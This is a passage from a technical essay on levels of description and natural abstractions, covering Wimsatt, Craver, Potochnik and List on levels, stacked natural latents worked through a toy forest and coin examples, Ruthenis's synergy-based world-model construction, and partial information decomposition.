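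In 1976, William Wimsatt replaced the ladder of levels with a tree that branches from subatomic particles towards astronomical objects, human societies and ecosystems. Craver counts ten features in Wimsatt's account of levels. Things at higher levels are typically larger and are made up of things from lower levels. Laws, causes and forces mostly operate within one level, and things mostly detect others at their own level. Each level tends to have its own theories, techniques and disciplines. The remaining feature, predictability, comes closest to a definition. Wimsatt calls levels "local maxima of regularity and predictability", meaning that they would appear as peaks on a plot of predictability against size.

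The account is hard to refute because no level has to have all ten features. Craver has also asked what kinds of regularity count towards a peak, and there is no agreed way to count them. Wimsatt's peaks resemble closure, but closure has an exact condition for a given variable, while plotting predictability against size requires first choosing the variables.

Wimsatt's partial answer is what he calls robustness. A real level should be detectable in several independent ways, so it should not matter much if one criterion fails. This is loosely similar to the redundancy condition on natural latents. He also accepts that levels sometimes break down. An organism's anatomy, physiology and genetics are perspectives on it, each with its own variables, and they need not stand in any part–whole relation. When it is unclear even which perspective a problem belongs to, he calls the situation a causal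 thicket, and he thinks most of psychology and social life is like this. If he is right, levels are least orderly in the areas that people's values mostly concern.

To clear up the confusion, Craver asks three questions about any use of the word "level": what is being sorted, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. His own proposal, levels of mechanisms, gives no general answer to the last question. A component is at a lower level than the mechanism it helps to work. A rat's ability to find its way through a maze depends on a mechanism in the hippocampus that forms a map, which depends on changes in the connections between cells, which depend on receptor molecules. But there is no answer to whether a part of one receptor is on the same level as a protein in another component. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, adds that there are often several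 equally correct ways to divide a mechanism, so it may have no single correct number of levels. This makes route independence doubtful from the start for an agent that builds levels out of groupings.

Angela Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, doubts that the concept of levels is worth saving. She argues that ordering things by parts, by size, by speed or by abstractness gives different results. In an old water system, for example, the solder in a joint deforms slowly, but the network failure that eventually follows is sudden, so the larger process is the faster one. A sodium ion, like a liver, can be part of an elephant, but it can also be part of some salt water. If one counts levels down from the whole, the ion may change level when it moves from one to the other. She concludes that composition gives nesting but not levels, and that scientists should not presume the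 world has levels at all. *Defending Levels*, an abstract from a 2022 philosophy of science conference, argues that giving up the concept is an overreaction, because its different senses serve different purposes.

Potochnik's examples are convincing evidence against a single set of levels that applies to all of nature. They are a weaker objection to the levels an embedded agent needs, because none of the five tests requires a rule for deciding whether a whale and a yeast cell are on the same level. An agent's models of a whale can nest, and so can its models of yeast, without the levels in one matching the levels in the other. The examples are a bigger problem for the hope that all minds will discover the same global hierarchy.

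### List's systems of levels

List makes the idea of a hierarchy precise without assuming a ladder. His system consists of a collection of levels and a collection of mappings from lower levels to higher ones. A mapping from L to L′ means that the facts at L fix the facts at L′, so that nothing can differ at L′ unless something differs at L. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The mappings have to satisfy three conditions:

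- If the system has a mapping from L to L′ and one from L′ to L″, it also has the combined mapping from L to L″.
- Every level has a mapping to itself that changes nothing.
- There is at most one mapping from any level to any other.

In the simplest example, levels differ only in grain. Each level sorts all the ways the world could be into groups, and one level is above another if each of its groups is a union of the other's groups. For the gear, colour sorts the six possible positions into two groups of three, and letter sorts them into three groups of two. Both levels are above the level that specifies the exact tooth, but neither is above the other. List's more realistic example is biology and geology, which both presumably depend on physics, although neither depends on the other. He also shows that there need not be a lowest level, since every level could depend on one below it.

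Nesting holds along every mapping in such a system, and the third condition guarantees route independence by definition. Suppose two routes from the votes use different district boundaries, and Ada wins the most districts on one route while Ben does on the other. Under List's conditions, one can't treat "the winner of the most districts" as one variable and has to split it into two, one for each set of boundaries. The conditions don't favour either route. An agent that wants to know whether its summaries depend on an arbitrary grouping still has to check.

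List's framework does not require levels to pass the other three tests. He extends it to systems that change over time, deriving the probabilities at the higher level from those at the lower one, but he does not require a level's present state to be enough to predict its next one. The two halves of the gear therefore count as a level even though they fail closure. He also does not require every act on the lower level to have a counterpart on the higher one. And since colour and letter can both belong to the same system, two agents can each use a legitimate level and fail to agree.

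List's framework also starts from a complete set of possible worlds and exact mappings between them. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has neither, so although the framework can describe levels that already fit together, it can't help her decide what to do with models that conflict.

### Whether thermodynamics is a clean case

The standard example of two levels that fit together is thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell's temperature example also relies on it. In 2026 a critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis argued that even here, deriving the higher level from the lower one requires choices that the physics leaves open.

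The argument begins with entropy, which physicists define by counting the microscopic states compatible with what one can see at the large scale. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states. To get a finite number, a physicist has to divide the range of states into small cells, whose size they choose, and count those. This division also affects the second law of thermodynamics, because the entropy of an isolated gas stays constant when calculated from the exact probability distribution and rises only when one ignores detail smaller than the cells.

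The critic adds three difficulties. The laws of molecular motion work equally well backwards, so to explain why entropy increases towards the future, physicists have to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The usual derivation treats particles as non-interacting, but thermodynamics also works for liquids and solids. And no single microscopic quantity corresponds to temperature in every system, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. If the higher level depends on so many extra decisions and assumptions, other observers might make different ones and find other variables "natural".

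Some of these difficulties do not depend on the observer. If the universe began with low entropy, that is true for every agent in it. A derivation that covers only dilute gases is incomplete, but that does not make it arbitrary. A higher-level variable can also be natural even if very different things can realise it, because a natural latent depends on the statistical relations between a system's parts, not on what they are made of.

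The choice of cell size is mostly harmless. For a classical gas with a fixed number of molecules, using smaller cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Differences in entropy stay the same, and so do the temperature and pressure, which depend only on how entropy changes with energy and volume.

A more serious choice is which large-scale variables to keep. The best reply is Wentworth's argument that chaotic motion soon destroys nearly all usable information about where the molecules started, leaving the energy, the number of particles and the volume. An observer could instead record how many molecules are moving left, but after a few collisions that number would be useless to anyone for prediction.

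The variables that a good summary must include depend on the timescale. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit at room temperature for years without noticeably reacting, so over an afternoon a good summary has to include the amount of each gas. Over a period long enough for them to turn into water, only the numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms stay constant. Two observers who care about different timescales would keep different variables, and both would be right. Their levels of description still nest, because the amounts of hydrogen, oxygen and water determine the numbers of atoms, which makes the long-timescale variables a function of the short-timescale ones.

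This defence is weaker for the choice of grouping. The choice does not matter in a gas at equilibrium, where cutting the gas into cubes or slabs gives the same temperature. It did matter for the three coin flips, where the natural latent depended on who pooled their observations. So the critic is right that a physical system does not come with its groupings already marked, though in a gas this makes little difference, as Wentworth says. Someone would have to establish route independence separately for cells, organisms and societies before concluding the same about them.

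## Natural latents of natural latents

All trees share some features, but firs also share needles and acacias share thorns. This makes it hard to find a natural latent over a large collection of individual trees. A summary of what every tree shares fails to mediate, because two firs still resemble each other in ways it leaves out. A summary that also covers needles and thorns fails redundancy, because nobody can learn about thorns by looking at a fir.

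In an online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's work, a commenter proposed building the concept "tree" in two steps. The first is to find one natural latent over individual firs, another over acacias and another over elms. The second is to treat these latents as observed variables and look for a natural latent over them, which the commenter called a second-order natural latent. Facts about firs that don't carry over to acacias now belong to a single variable, the fir latent, so "tree" does not have to explain them. The second step can be repeated any number of times, and the commenter's list ran from individual trees up to plants, living organisms and physical objects.

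The "fir" latent here consists of general facts about firs, such as the colour of their needles, which a newcomer to a region would have to learn. It does not include whether a particular plant is a fir.

One could also relax mediation so that, given the general facts about trees, each tree only has to be independent of all but a few others. That would allow for two saplings from the same parent, but not for firs, since each fir has needles in common with every other fir in the forest. So the two-step construction looks better.

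The theorem in the September 2025 paper covers a single level. The paper doesn't show what happens when the latents of one level become the observed variables of the next, but most of the answer follows from its definitions and elementary facts about entropy.

### Redundancy passes down the stack

Let X be one fir, Λ the fir latent and T the tree latent. Redundancy at the lower level means that Λ = f(X) for some function f, and redundancy at the upper level means that T = g(Λ) for some function g. Therefore

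T = g(f(X))

If a single fir reveals the general facts about firs, and those reveal the general facts about trees, then a single fir reveals the general facts about trees. The same argument works for any number of levels, so stacked natural latents automatically pass the nesting test. They also pass a stricter version, because each higher variable is a function of any one of the variables beneath it.

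If the functions are approximate, their errors at worst add up, by the same inequality as for nesting. If each of four steps has an error of 0.05 bits, someone who sees a single bottom variable has at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the top. For a yes-or-no variable that is nearly always "yes", 0.05 bits means about one "no" in 180 cases, and 0.2 bits means about one in 32.

The error can be smaller than the bound. Suppose each level is a noisy copy of a fair bit from the level below, and each copy is wrong 0.56% of the time, which gives an error of 0.05 bits per step. After four steps the uncertainty is about 0.15 bits. The bound is larger because it includes uncertainty about which copies went wrong, while predicting the top bit from the bottom one only requires knowing whether they differ.

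### What the stack can leave out

Mediation does not pass down in the same way. A toy forest with four trees shows why. Four facts about the region are independent of each other, and each is as likely to be true as false:

- A: the region's trees have thick bark.
- B₁: its firs have blue needles.
- B₂: its acacias have thorns.
- C: a fire crossed the hill last summer, scorching the trees there.

A fir and an acacia stand on the hill, and another fir and acacia stand in the valley. The hill fir reveals (A, B₁, C), the valley fir (A, B₁), the hill acacia (A, B₂, C), and the valley acacia (A, B₂).

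The natural latent over the two firs is (A, B₁). Either fir determines it, and given this latent, the valley fir provides no further information, so the firs are conditionally independent. Similarly, (A, B₂) is the natural latent over the acacias. The natural latent over these two latents is A, because both contain A, and B₁ and B₂ are independent. Every condition holds exactly at both levels.

But the hill fir and the hill acacia are either both scorched or both unscorched, so someone who knows all three latents can still learn something about the hill acacia by looking at the hill fir. No level of the stack accounts for the fire. Two firs also share information that A leaves out, but the fir latent B₁ accounts for it.

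The stack needs one more premise, which is that the groups interact only through their latents. Write G₁ for everything in the first group, G₂ for everything in the second, and so on. The premise is

P(g₁, …, gₘ | λ₁, …, λₘ) = P(g₁ | λ₁) × … × P(gₘ | λₘ)

If this holds, the top latent T mediates between whole groups as well as between their latents, because the rest of each group depends only on its own latent. An agent could then generate a forest from the top down by sampling the general facts about trees, then the facts about each species given those, and then each tree given the facts about its species.

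For two groups with exact latents, one can calculate how badly the premise fails:

I(G₁; G₂ | T) = I(G₁; G₂) − I(Λ₁; Λ₂)

The left side is the top latent's mediation error for the two groups. The right side is the information that the groups share minus the information that their latents share. The formula holds because each group determines T, so conditioning on T removes exactly H(T) bits from what the groups share. The latents also share exactly H(T) bits, because T mediates between them. In the forest, the firs and acacias share A and C, which is 2 bits, while their latents share only A, so the difference is the one bit about the fire.

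An agent that checks mediation separately within each group and then among the latents will miss this error. To find it, the agent has to compare members of different groups directly at the bottom level. Checking every such pair can take a lot of computation, and avoiding that computation is one reason to have higher levels.

The premise is plausible for some physical systems. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Over a long enough period, the process may scramble everything in the state except one part, which almost certainly stays the same. That part is then an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period.

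One can stack such latents for the sealed mixture of hydrogen and oxygen discussed earlier by taking several moments from one afternoon and several from a later one, after the gases have had time to turn into water. The latent for each afternoon includes the amount of each gas, and the latent over both afternoons keeps only the numbers of atoms. The premise holds to a good approximation because the afternoons are so far apart. If the two groups of moments were a billionth of a second apart, many molecules would still be close to where they were, and the groups would share a great deal of information that is in neither latent.

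### Different groupings, same top

The forest also shows how much the middle level depends on the grouping. Suppose an agent groups the trees by place. The two hill trees share (A, C), and the two valley trees share only A. Both are exact natural latents. The latent over these two is again A, so the top level is the same as before, but the middle level now describes the fire and leaves out the needles and thorns. The only other way to divide the trees into two pairs also leads to A.

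| Pairs of trees | Middle latents | Top latent | Shared by the pairs but not by their latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firs; two acacias | (A, B₁); (A, B₂) | A | 1 bit |
| Two hill trees; two valley trees | (A, C); A | A | 2 bits |
| Hill fir and valley acacia; valley fir and hill acacia | A; A | A | 3 bits |

In the exact case, if a stack ends in a single latent T, then T is the common part of all the bottom variables, however they are grouped. This common part, K, is the largest variable that one can compute from each bottom variable separately. Redundancy passes down the stack, so one can compute T from each bottom variable, which makes T a function of K.

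In the other direction, K is a function of each member of any group at the bottom level, so K is redundant over that group. The group's natural latent is its largest redundant latent, so K is a function of that latent too. This is true of every group, so K is redundant over the latents at the next level. Repeating this step up to the top level shows that K is a function of T. Since T is also a function of K, the two differ only in the labels of their values.

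Claude Shannon proposed a more general way to see this in 1953. He treated two variables as the same information if each is a function of the other, and ranked one variable above another if it determines the other (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, 2023). Any two variables then have a smallest variable above both, which is the pair, and a largest variable below both, which is their common part. (This ranking runs the opposite way from levels of description, where the summary is on top.) *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) states that taking common parts is associative, so the common part of X₁ with the common part of X₂ and X₃ is the same as the common part of X₃ with the common part of X₁ and X₂. Since the order of the variables doesn't matter either, every way of grouping them gives the same result.

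Taking latents of latents is useful to an agent with little memory. Delsol and colleagues give a procedure for finding the common part of two variables from their joint probability table, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of possible values. A latent over a group never has more values than any variable in the group. An agent could therefore find the top latent of a stack over 100 variables, each with ten possible values, by working through 99 tables of at most 100 entries each, whereas the full joint distribution would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

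Route independence therefore holds for the top of the stack and fails below it. A different commenter made much the same point about trees grouped by whose backyard they stand in. An agent can't recover the species from summaries of the trees in each backyard. In the commenter's second example, the members of one ideological movement live under many governments, and the citizens of one country belong to many movements, so summaries of the movements can't be worked out from summaries of the countries, or vice versa.

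The same comment suggested choosing the groups so that the latents at each level have the smallest possible errors. This rule doesn't distinguish between the three groupings in the toy forest, because the latents are exact under all of them. The groupings do differ in the last column of the table, which shows that grouping by species leaves out the least of what the pairs share. In this sense it is the best of the three, even though it doesn't capture the fire.

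A weaker form of route independence holds when the latents are approximate. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build two levels with different groupings, and every mediation and redundancy error is at most 0.05 bits. Any bottom variable determines Alice's top latent to within 0.1 bits. By the one-level theorem, each of Bob's middle latents then determines it to within 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25 bits. Applying the theorem again, Bob's top latent determines Alice's to within 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.55 bits. This error is modest if the top latent has twenty bits of content, but very large if it is a yes-or-no variable, which has at most one bit.

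### Kinds rather than wholes

Since the top is a function of every bottom variable, it can't contain anything that is absent from even one of them. It also can't hold more information than the smallest of them:

H(T) ≤ H(Xᵢ) for every i

If a single bottom variable carries only one bit, no latent above it can carry more. With approximate redundancy, the limit rises only by the accumulated error.

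This suits concepts such as "tree" or "plant", which are meant to describe what their members have in common. It also suits some properties of whole objects. For example, the position and orientation of a rigid chair can be approximately inferred from those of any one of its parts, given the chair's shape. But the shape of a storm can't be inferred from one weather station's pressure reading, nor the gear ratio of a pair from a single gear. Strong redundancy therefore stacks latents into a hierarchy of kinds, but not into one that runs from molecules to cells to organisms, because what makes something a cow would then have to be readable from each of its molecules.

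Even as an account of kinds, the exact version is very demanding. A single stump that has lost its bark removes bark from the top of the forest's hierarchy. Adding a variable at the bottom can never enlarge the common part, which is often empty already. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) states that it vanishes for most distributions of practical interest. The two noisy bits discussed earlier are an example.

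The result about routes is therefore true but nearly trivial for most realistic sets of variables, because all exact routes lead to the same top-level latent, which is usually a constant. An agent needs approximate latents with small errors, and a grouping that gives small errors at one level does not guarantee them at the next.

### Weaker redundancy and larger chunks

Higher levels can include more under the weak form of redundancy, which requires only that the latent be recoverable after any single variable is dropped. A stack built this way can hold facts that can't be recovered from any single bottom-level variable.

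Suppose there are three groups of three variables, where any two members of a group determine its latent and any two of those latents determine the top latent. Whether the top latent can be recovered depends on which variables are lost, as well as how many. If an entire group and one member of each of the others are lost, the remaining four variables still determine the top latent. But losing only four variables, two from each of two groups, may make it unrecoverable, because that could leave just one group's latent intact.

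Under the weak form, even the top latent depends on the route. In the toy forest, each of the four facts shows on at least two trees, so removing any one tree loses none of them. If an agent puts all four trees into one group, the weak natural latent is (A, B₁, B₂, C), or 4 bits. If the agent works in pairs, the weak and strong forms coincide for exact latents, because dropping one of two variables leaves only the other. The top is then A, or 1 bit. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell remark that a natural latent over many variables can depend on constraints that hold only among subsets of them. The needles, thorns and scorch marks are such constraints. The weak latent includes them when all the trees are in one group, but may lose them when the grouping separates the trees that share them.

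An agent can also loosen the requirement by merging several bottom variables into larger chunks and requiring only that each chunk reveal the latent. If it merges the two firs into one variable and the two acacias into another, the natural latent over these is (A, C), which now includes the fire. Merging by place gives (A, B₁, B₂), and merging the mixed pairs gives all four facts. Each result recovers exactly what the corresponding stack had left out. In this forest, the chunks retain much more than the strict stack, which retains almost nothing. But their result depends on how the agent formed them, whereas the strict stack gives the same result by every route.

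Facts that hold only on average also require chunks. Suppose two mints make the bent coins described earlier. Nine in ten of the eastern mint's coins are type A, which usually lands heads, and the rest are type B, which usually lands tails. The western mint has the proportions reversed. A collector has a bag of coins all from one mint, and each mint is equally likely.

Knowing the type of one coin leaves the collector with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the mint. Flipping that coin cannot reduce the uncertainty further, because the flips depend on the mint only through the coin's type. The mint is therefore a poor latent over single coins, however many times the collector flips each one. But knowing the types of five coins leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, so the mint is a fairly good latent over batches of five.

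The collector can't see the types directly, but five flips determine a coin's type to within about 0.04 bits. Adding the error for the mint to the errors for all five coins shows that, after five flips of each coin, the remaining uncertainty about the mint is at most about a quarter of a bit. A direct calculation gives only about 0.05 bits. The bound is loose because a mistake about one coin seldom changes which mint looks more likely.

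In this example, five flips were enough for the coin and 25 for the mint. If the mints belonged to two countries in the same proportions, the collector would need 125 flips, from 25 coins and five mints, to identify the country about as reliably. Higher levels take more bottom-level data to identify. Similarly, nobody could learn what trees are generally like from firs alone, so the concept of a tree should be a latent over batches that each contain many species.

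### Whether two agents agree at every level

Suppose two agents assign the same probabilities to the bottom variables and find exact natural latents over the same groups. As explained earlier, their first-level latents then match up to labels, so they have the same observed variables for the next level. If they group the variables in the same way at each level, their exact natural latents pass the test of agreement at every level.

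Without shared groupings, the agents are guaranteed to agree only at the top level. An agent who groups the forest by species and one who groups it by place will both know about the bark. But neither could translate the other's middle level, because the first knows nothing about the fire and the second knows nothing about needles or thorns.

Approximation errors loosen the bound on agreement more than the bound on redundancy. Suppose again that every error is at most 0.05 bits. By the one-level theorem, Bob's latent for a group determines Alice's to within 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15 bits. One level higher, Alice's own lower latents determine her latent to within 0.05 bits, so Bob's lower latents determine it to within 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2 bits. His latent at that level then determines hers to within 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.45 bits. The bound rises to 1.05 bits at the third level and 2.25 bits at the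 fourth, while the bound on redundancy over the same four levels is 0.2 bits.

The bound on disagreement grows so quickly because it sums over every group in the tree. With two members to a group, four levels contain 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 groups, each contributing 0.15 bits. The actual disagreement may be far smaller, as it was for the coins. But this argument guarantees agreement to within 0.05 bits at the fourth level only if the agents' errors are about 0.001 bits or less at every step.

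Agreement is also harder when the agents have seen different things. Someone from a region where only firs grow will have a concept of "tree" that includes everything firs share, so her "tree" is a traveller's "fir". In the exact case, if the traveller has seen all her trees and others, his top latent is a function of hers. He could derive his general concept from her narrower one by leaving out the needles, but she couldn't know to do this from seeing only firs.

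Both agents also need a way to find the groups. To find the latent over firs, an agent has to know which trees are firs, and to recognise a fir it helps to know what firs are like. Clustering programs commonly deal with this circularity by starting from a rough guess, then assigning each item to the cluster it fits best, recalculating what each cluster is like, and repeating until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different clusters. If the data contain clear clusters, most runs may find the same ones, but the theorem about natural latents does not guarantee this.

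Even agents who agree on every latent may disagree about what to add when they move back down a level. Going from "tree" to "fir" requires information that the higher level dropped. Delsol and colleagues show that for any variable and a summary of it, there is a complementary variable that has no part in common with the summary and restores the original when combined with it. To build one, list the values of the original that are compatible with each value of the summary and number them. The complementary variable is the original value's number in its list, so it depends on how each list is ordered.

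In the forest, an agent that knows A can recover (A, B₁) from one more bit. That bit can be whether the needles are blue or whether A and B₁ have the same truth value. But an agent that stores only the colour and one that stores only whether A and B₁ match can't translate between the two without also knowing A. Two agents can therefore share both "tree" and "fir" and still have no common variable for what distinguishes a fir from other trees.

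## Wholes that cannot be read off from any one part

It is impossible to tell from a single atom that it came from a dog, because cats also contain carbon, oxygen and hydrogen. The variable "what animal is this?" is therefore not redundant over the atoms, so it cannot be a natural latent over them. Stacking natural latents in levels doesn't help, because the top latent can contain only information that is recoverable from each bottom variable alone.

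But a few atoms are enough if they are the right ones. A paw, a head, a heart or one strand of DNA is enough to identify a dog. The weak form of redundancy instead requires too little, since the latent need only be recoverable after the loss of any one atom, whereas a dog remains recognisable after losing a whole leg.

A compromise would be to require that almost any random sample of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the animal. However, the number of atoms needed depends on where they come from. A reader can tell what a book is about from a short passage, but would need far more letters picked at random from the whole book. In other systems, scattered pieces are more informative. If only the relative positions of a machine's arms reveal its state, one atom from each of three arms may reveal more than thousands from a single arm.

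### Information that only a set carries

Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or, Z, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only X still has even odds on Z, as does someone who knows only Y, but someone who knows both can work out Z:

I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z) = 0, but I(X, Y; Z) = 1 bit

**Synergistic information** is information that a set of variables carries together but no smaller subset of them carries. In one respect it is the reverse of redundancy, because conditioning on a natural latent removes the information that the observed variables share, while conditioning on Z makes X and Y share information. X and Y are independent, but once Z is known, either one determines the other.

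In the September 2025 research agenda *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, Thane Ruthenis tries to build a hierarchy of abstractions from both redundancy and synergy. The agenda is a sketch, and Ruthenis offered bounties for finding holes in it in the opening post, *Research Agenda*.

The usual definition of synergy needs a target, such as Z. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives a definition that does without one. The synergistic variable of a set X₁, …, Xₙ is the variable S that solves this problem:

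maximise I(X₁, …, Xₙ; S), subject to S having no mutual information with any smaller subset of the X's

For two fair coin flips, S is their exclusive-or. Ruthenis's larger example is a picture of 100 by 100 cells in which eight adjacent cells are always lit. He takes S to be the shape they make, arguing that it gives almost no information about any particular subset of cells. This fails for large subsets, because someone who sees every cell except one can count the lit cells and work out the missing one. Under the definition as written, the full grid therefore has no synergistic information.

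The same is true of anything that survives the loss of a part, such as a dog. Ruthenis accepts that "dog" is not the synergistic variable of all the dog's atoms, or of any one subset of them. He instead uses synergy at an intermediate step.

### Ruthenis's construction

The goal is the shortest description of a set of variables. An agent should replace them with new variables, each a function of the old ones, that together preserve all the information and have the smallest possible total entropy. The procedure has six steps:

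1. For every subset of the original variables, compute the synergistic variable.
2. Put these in one pool with the originals, and treat them all alike from then on.
3. For every subset of the pool, compute a variable that holds everything its members have in common.
4. Whenever one subset contains another, remove what the larger one has in common from the smaller one's variable.
5. Delete any variable that is now empty or nearly so.
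6. If the subset behind one surviving variable contains the subset behind another, place the first variable higher.

He uses "factors" for the variables that survive abstraction. Steps 3 to 6 work well by themselves on the toy forest from the previous section, with its facts about thick bark (A), the firs' blue needles (B₁), the acacias' thorns (B₂) and the fire on the hill (C). Suppose each tree also has a height unrelated to anything else.

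All four trees share A, so A goes at the top. The two firs share (A, B₁), so subtracting A leaves B₁. Likewise, the acacias leave B₂ and the two hill trees leave C. The other pairs and all the groups of three share only A, so subtracting it leaves nothing. At the bottom, each single tree keeps only its height.

When an agent stacked natural latents in this forest, it lost information about either the fire or the species, depending on how it grouped the trees. This construction keeps everything because it tries every grouping.

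Natural latents reappear once the agent conditions on the other factors. Thick bark is not a natural latent over the four trees, because the two firs also share the colour of their needles. But for an agent that knows B₁, B₂ and C, the trees have only A left in common, and A can be determined from any one tree, so A is an exact natural latent over all four. B₁ is an exact natural latent over the two firs for an agent that knows A and C.

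A factor need not be a concept in its own right. In Ruthenis's example, the stock list of a toy shop, one factor contains what all products share, and a lower one contains what distinguishes toys from products in general. The concept "toy" consists of both factors. The lower factor only modifies the higher one, so it may have no clear meaning by itself.

The toy shop also shows why the levels stack unevenly. A LEGO car shares features with all products, all toys, toy cars and construction sets, so it has four factors above its own details, while a non-toy product has only one. Adjusting a single parameter, such as the permitted error, therefore wouldn't move an agent up one level everywhere at once. Ruthenis compares this to the tower of abstractions being taller on Earth than on Mars, because Earth's includes cells, organisms and societies.

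One set of variables can also contain different sorts of hierarchy. In a machine made of gears and pulleys, some factors describe the state of a module, and others describe what gears are like in general. The first belong to an ordering by parts and the second to an ordering by kinds, as in the earlier gearbox example. The procedure finds both orderings but does not label which is which.

### How the dog fits in

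Ruthenis proposes that "dog" is a natural latent over functions of synergistic variables. A strand of DNA, the shape of the skull and the sound of the bark are each synergistic, because each depends on many atoms arranged in the right way. These features are redundant with one another, because each shows that the animal is a dog. Once someone knows that, they learn little about its bark from its DNA.

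This works only if the observer already knows that the object is an ordinary animal. If it might be a statue or a laboratory chimera, a dog's head does not guarantee dog DNA. As with the coins, learning a fact about the whole creates information that the parts share. The construction can go down a level as well as up, since the observer must know that the whole is an ordinary animal before they can read "dog" from the parts.

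He then claims that every natural latent is a function of the synergistic variable over the smaller pieces that make up each observed variable. He argues that only necessary pieces remain in a concept, because any other piece will vary between examples. If some dogs came with rocks attached and others with grass, a learner that treated these as part of the dog would form two concepts, "dog plus rocks" and "dog plus grass", or no usable concept.

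The biased die is a counterexample. Its bias is a fairly good natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, where the smaller pieces are single rolls. But any 499 rolls give almost the same estimate as 500, so practically none of the information about the bias is synergistic. The same is true of the temperature of a gas. Ruthenis allows that a latent may include other kinds of information, and he admits that his argument doesn't exclude a latent built from what each piece contributes separately. The claim is more plausible for things like computer programs, where one wrong instruction can break the whole program.

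### Double counting and other faults

The most serious of several faults Ruthenis identifies in his own procedure is that it does not produce the shortest description. Two coin flips have 2 bits of entropy, but adding their exclusive-or to the pool gives three variables of 1 bit each. The redundancy steps don't remove the extra bit, because no two of the three variables share any information.

The trouble can arise with any two independent fair bits, since they always have an exclusive-or, whether or not it means anything. In the forest, step 1 can add a variable for whether exactly one of "firs have blue needles" and "acacias have thorns" is true. Any fir and any acacia together reveal its value, so the later steps keep it as though it were a concept.

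Ruthenis tentatively replies that synergistic information is really about the model of the system, so the factors should add up to a larger total than it seemed. He warns that this idea is recent and may be confused. The reply does not help with the coins, because an agent that is certain how X and Y behave has 2 bits of uncertainty, and Z adds none.

A commenter suggested recording Z as an effect of X and Y. Z then adds only H(Z|X, Y) = 0 bits, and the total falls back to 2 bits. However, X is equally a function of Y and Z, so the probabilities do not determine which of the three is the effect, and two agents could choose differently. The commenter also thought one could leave synergy out, as the theory of condensation does, and accept a more approximate result, but Ruthenis thought synergy was too major a feature of reality to ignore.

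Subtraction can count information twice even without synergy. Suppose the region's firs have green, pale blue or dark blue needles, with equal probability, and its acacias reveal only whether the firs' needles are green or blue. All the trees share that distinction, which has 0.918 bits of entropy. The firs also share the shade of blue. Any separate variable that tells pale from dark must also take some value when the needles are green, and its entropy is at least 0.918 bits. The two entropies add up to at least 1.84 bits, although the colour itself has only 1.58. Ruthenis assumes that the world allows clean subtraction, at least approximately.

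The procedure also requires far too much computation. Three original variables have seven non-empty subsets, so the pool can hold seven variables, and step 3 has to examine 127 subsets of the pool. Four original variables raise that number to 32,767, and five raise it to over two billion. Ruthenis expects a practical version to guess which groups are worth trying, perhaps with machine learning. That would reintroduce the choice of groupings, which trying every subset had avoided.

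He also leaves open which exact definitions of redundancy and synergy to use, and the definition of synergy affects what the procedure finds. He mentions Shamir's scheme, a method of splitting a secret into shares so that a certain number of them reveal it and any fewer reveal nothing. A small scheme of this kind makes a simple model of the dog. Let the secret S be 0, 1 or 2, let R be another random number from the same range, and do all arithmetic on a clock with three hours, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The shares are

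X₁ = R, X₂ = R + S, X₃ = R + 2S

One share reveals nothing about S, but any two determine it, because S is the step between neighbouring shares. Ruthenis expects every pair to have the same synergistic variable, which the redundancy steps will then merge into one. That happens if the agent picks the difference between the two shares. But the definition also allows the agent to pick their sum, which is likewise independent of each of them and carries the same 1.58 bits. The sum of any two shares determines the third, so an agent that picks sums gets the three shares back under new labels and never finds S.

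### Partial information decomposition

Ruthenis noticed that his steps closely match an existing framework and took this as a sign that he was on to something real. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, or PID, which splits the information that several sources carry about a target into "atoms". With two sources S₁ and S₂ and a target T, there are four atoms. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, distinguish them by which quantities each one is part of:

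| Atom | Part of I(S₁; T) | Part of I(S₂; T) | Part of I(S₁, S₂; T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | yes | yes | yes |
| Unique to S₁ | yes | no | yes |
| Unique to S₂ | no | yes | yes |
| Synergistic | no | no | yes |

Each column must add up to the mutual information in its heading. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so one atom has to be defined before the rest can be calculated. With three sources, there are seven equations and 18 atoms. PID gives only amounts of information, in bits, whereas Ruthenis wants variables that an agent could store and use.

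Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that any source provides about each possible value of the target, averaged over those values. Their atoms are never negative, but the definition gives odd answers. If the target is a pair of independent coin flips and each source shows a different one, each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the redundancy is 1 bit even though the sources have nothing in common. To rule this out, many researchers want a property called **independent identity**, which requires independent sources to have zero redundancy about a target that is just the pair of them.

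Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reconsidering unique information* that with three sources this rule conflicts with the others. Let the sources be X, Y and their exclusive-or Z, and let the target be all three. Any two sources are independent and together determine the target, so by independent identity no two of them share any information about it. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, and these bits belong to separate atoms, which add up to 3 bits. The target has only 2 bits, so some other atom has to be −1 bit or less. The same surplus appears in Ruthenis's procedure.

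In reply to his posts, a commenter said that a recent impossibility result seemed to rule out a general PID with no negative parts. The commenter probably meant *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025), which had appeared a month earlier. The comment slightly overstates the result, because Williams and Beer's atoms are never negative for any number of sources. The result rules out a general PID that has no negative atoms and also satisfies independent identity.

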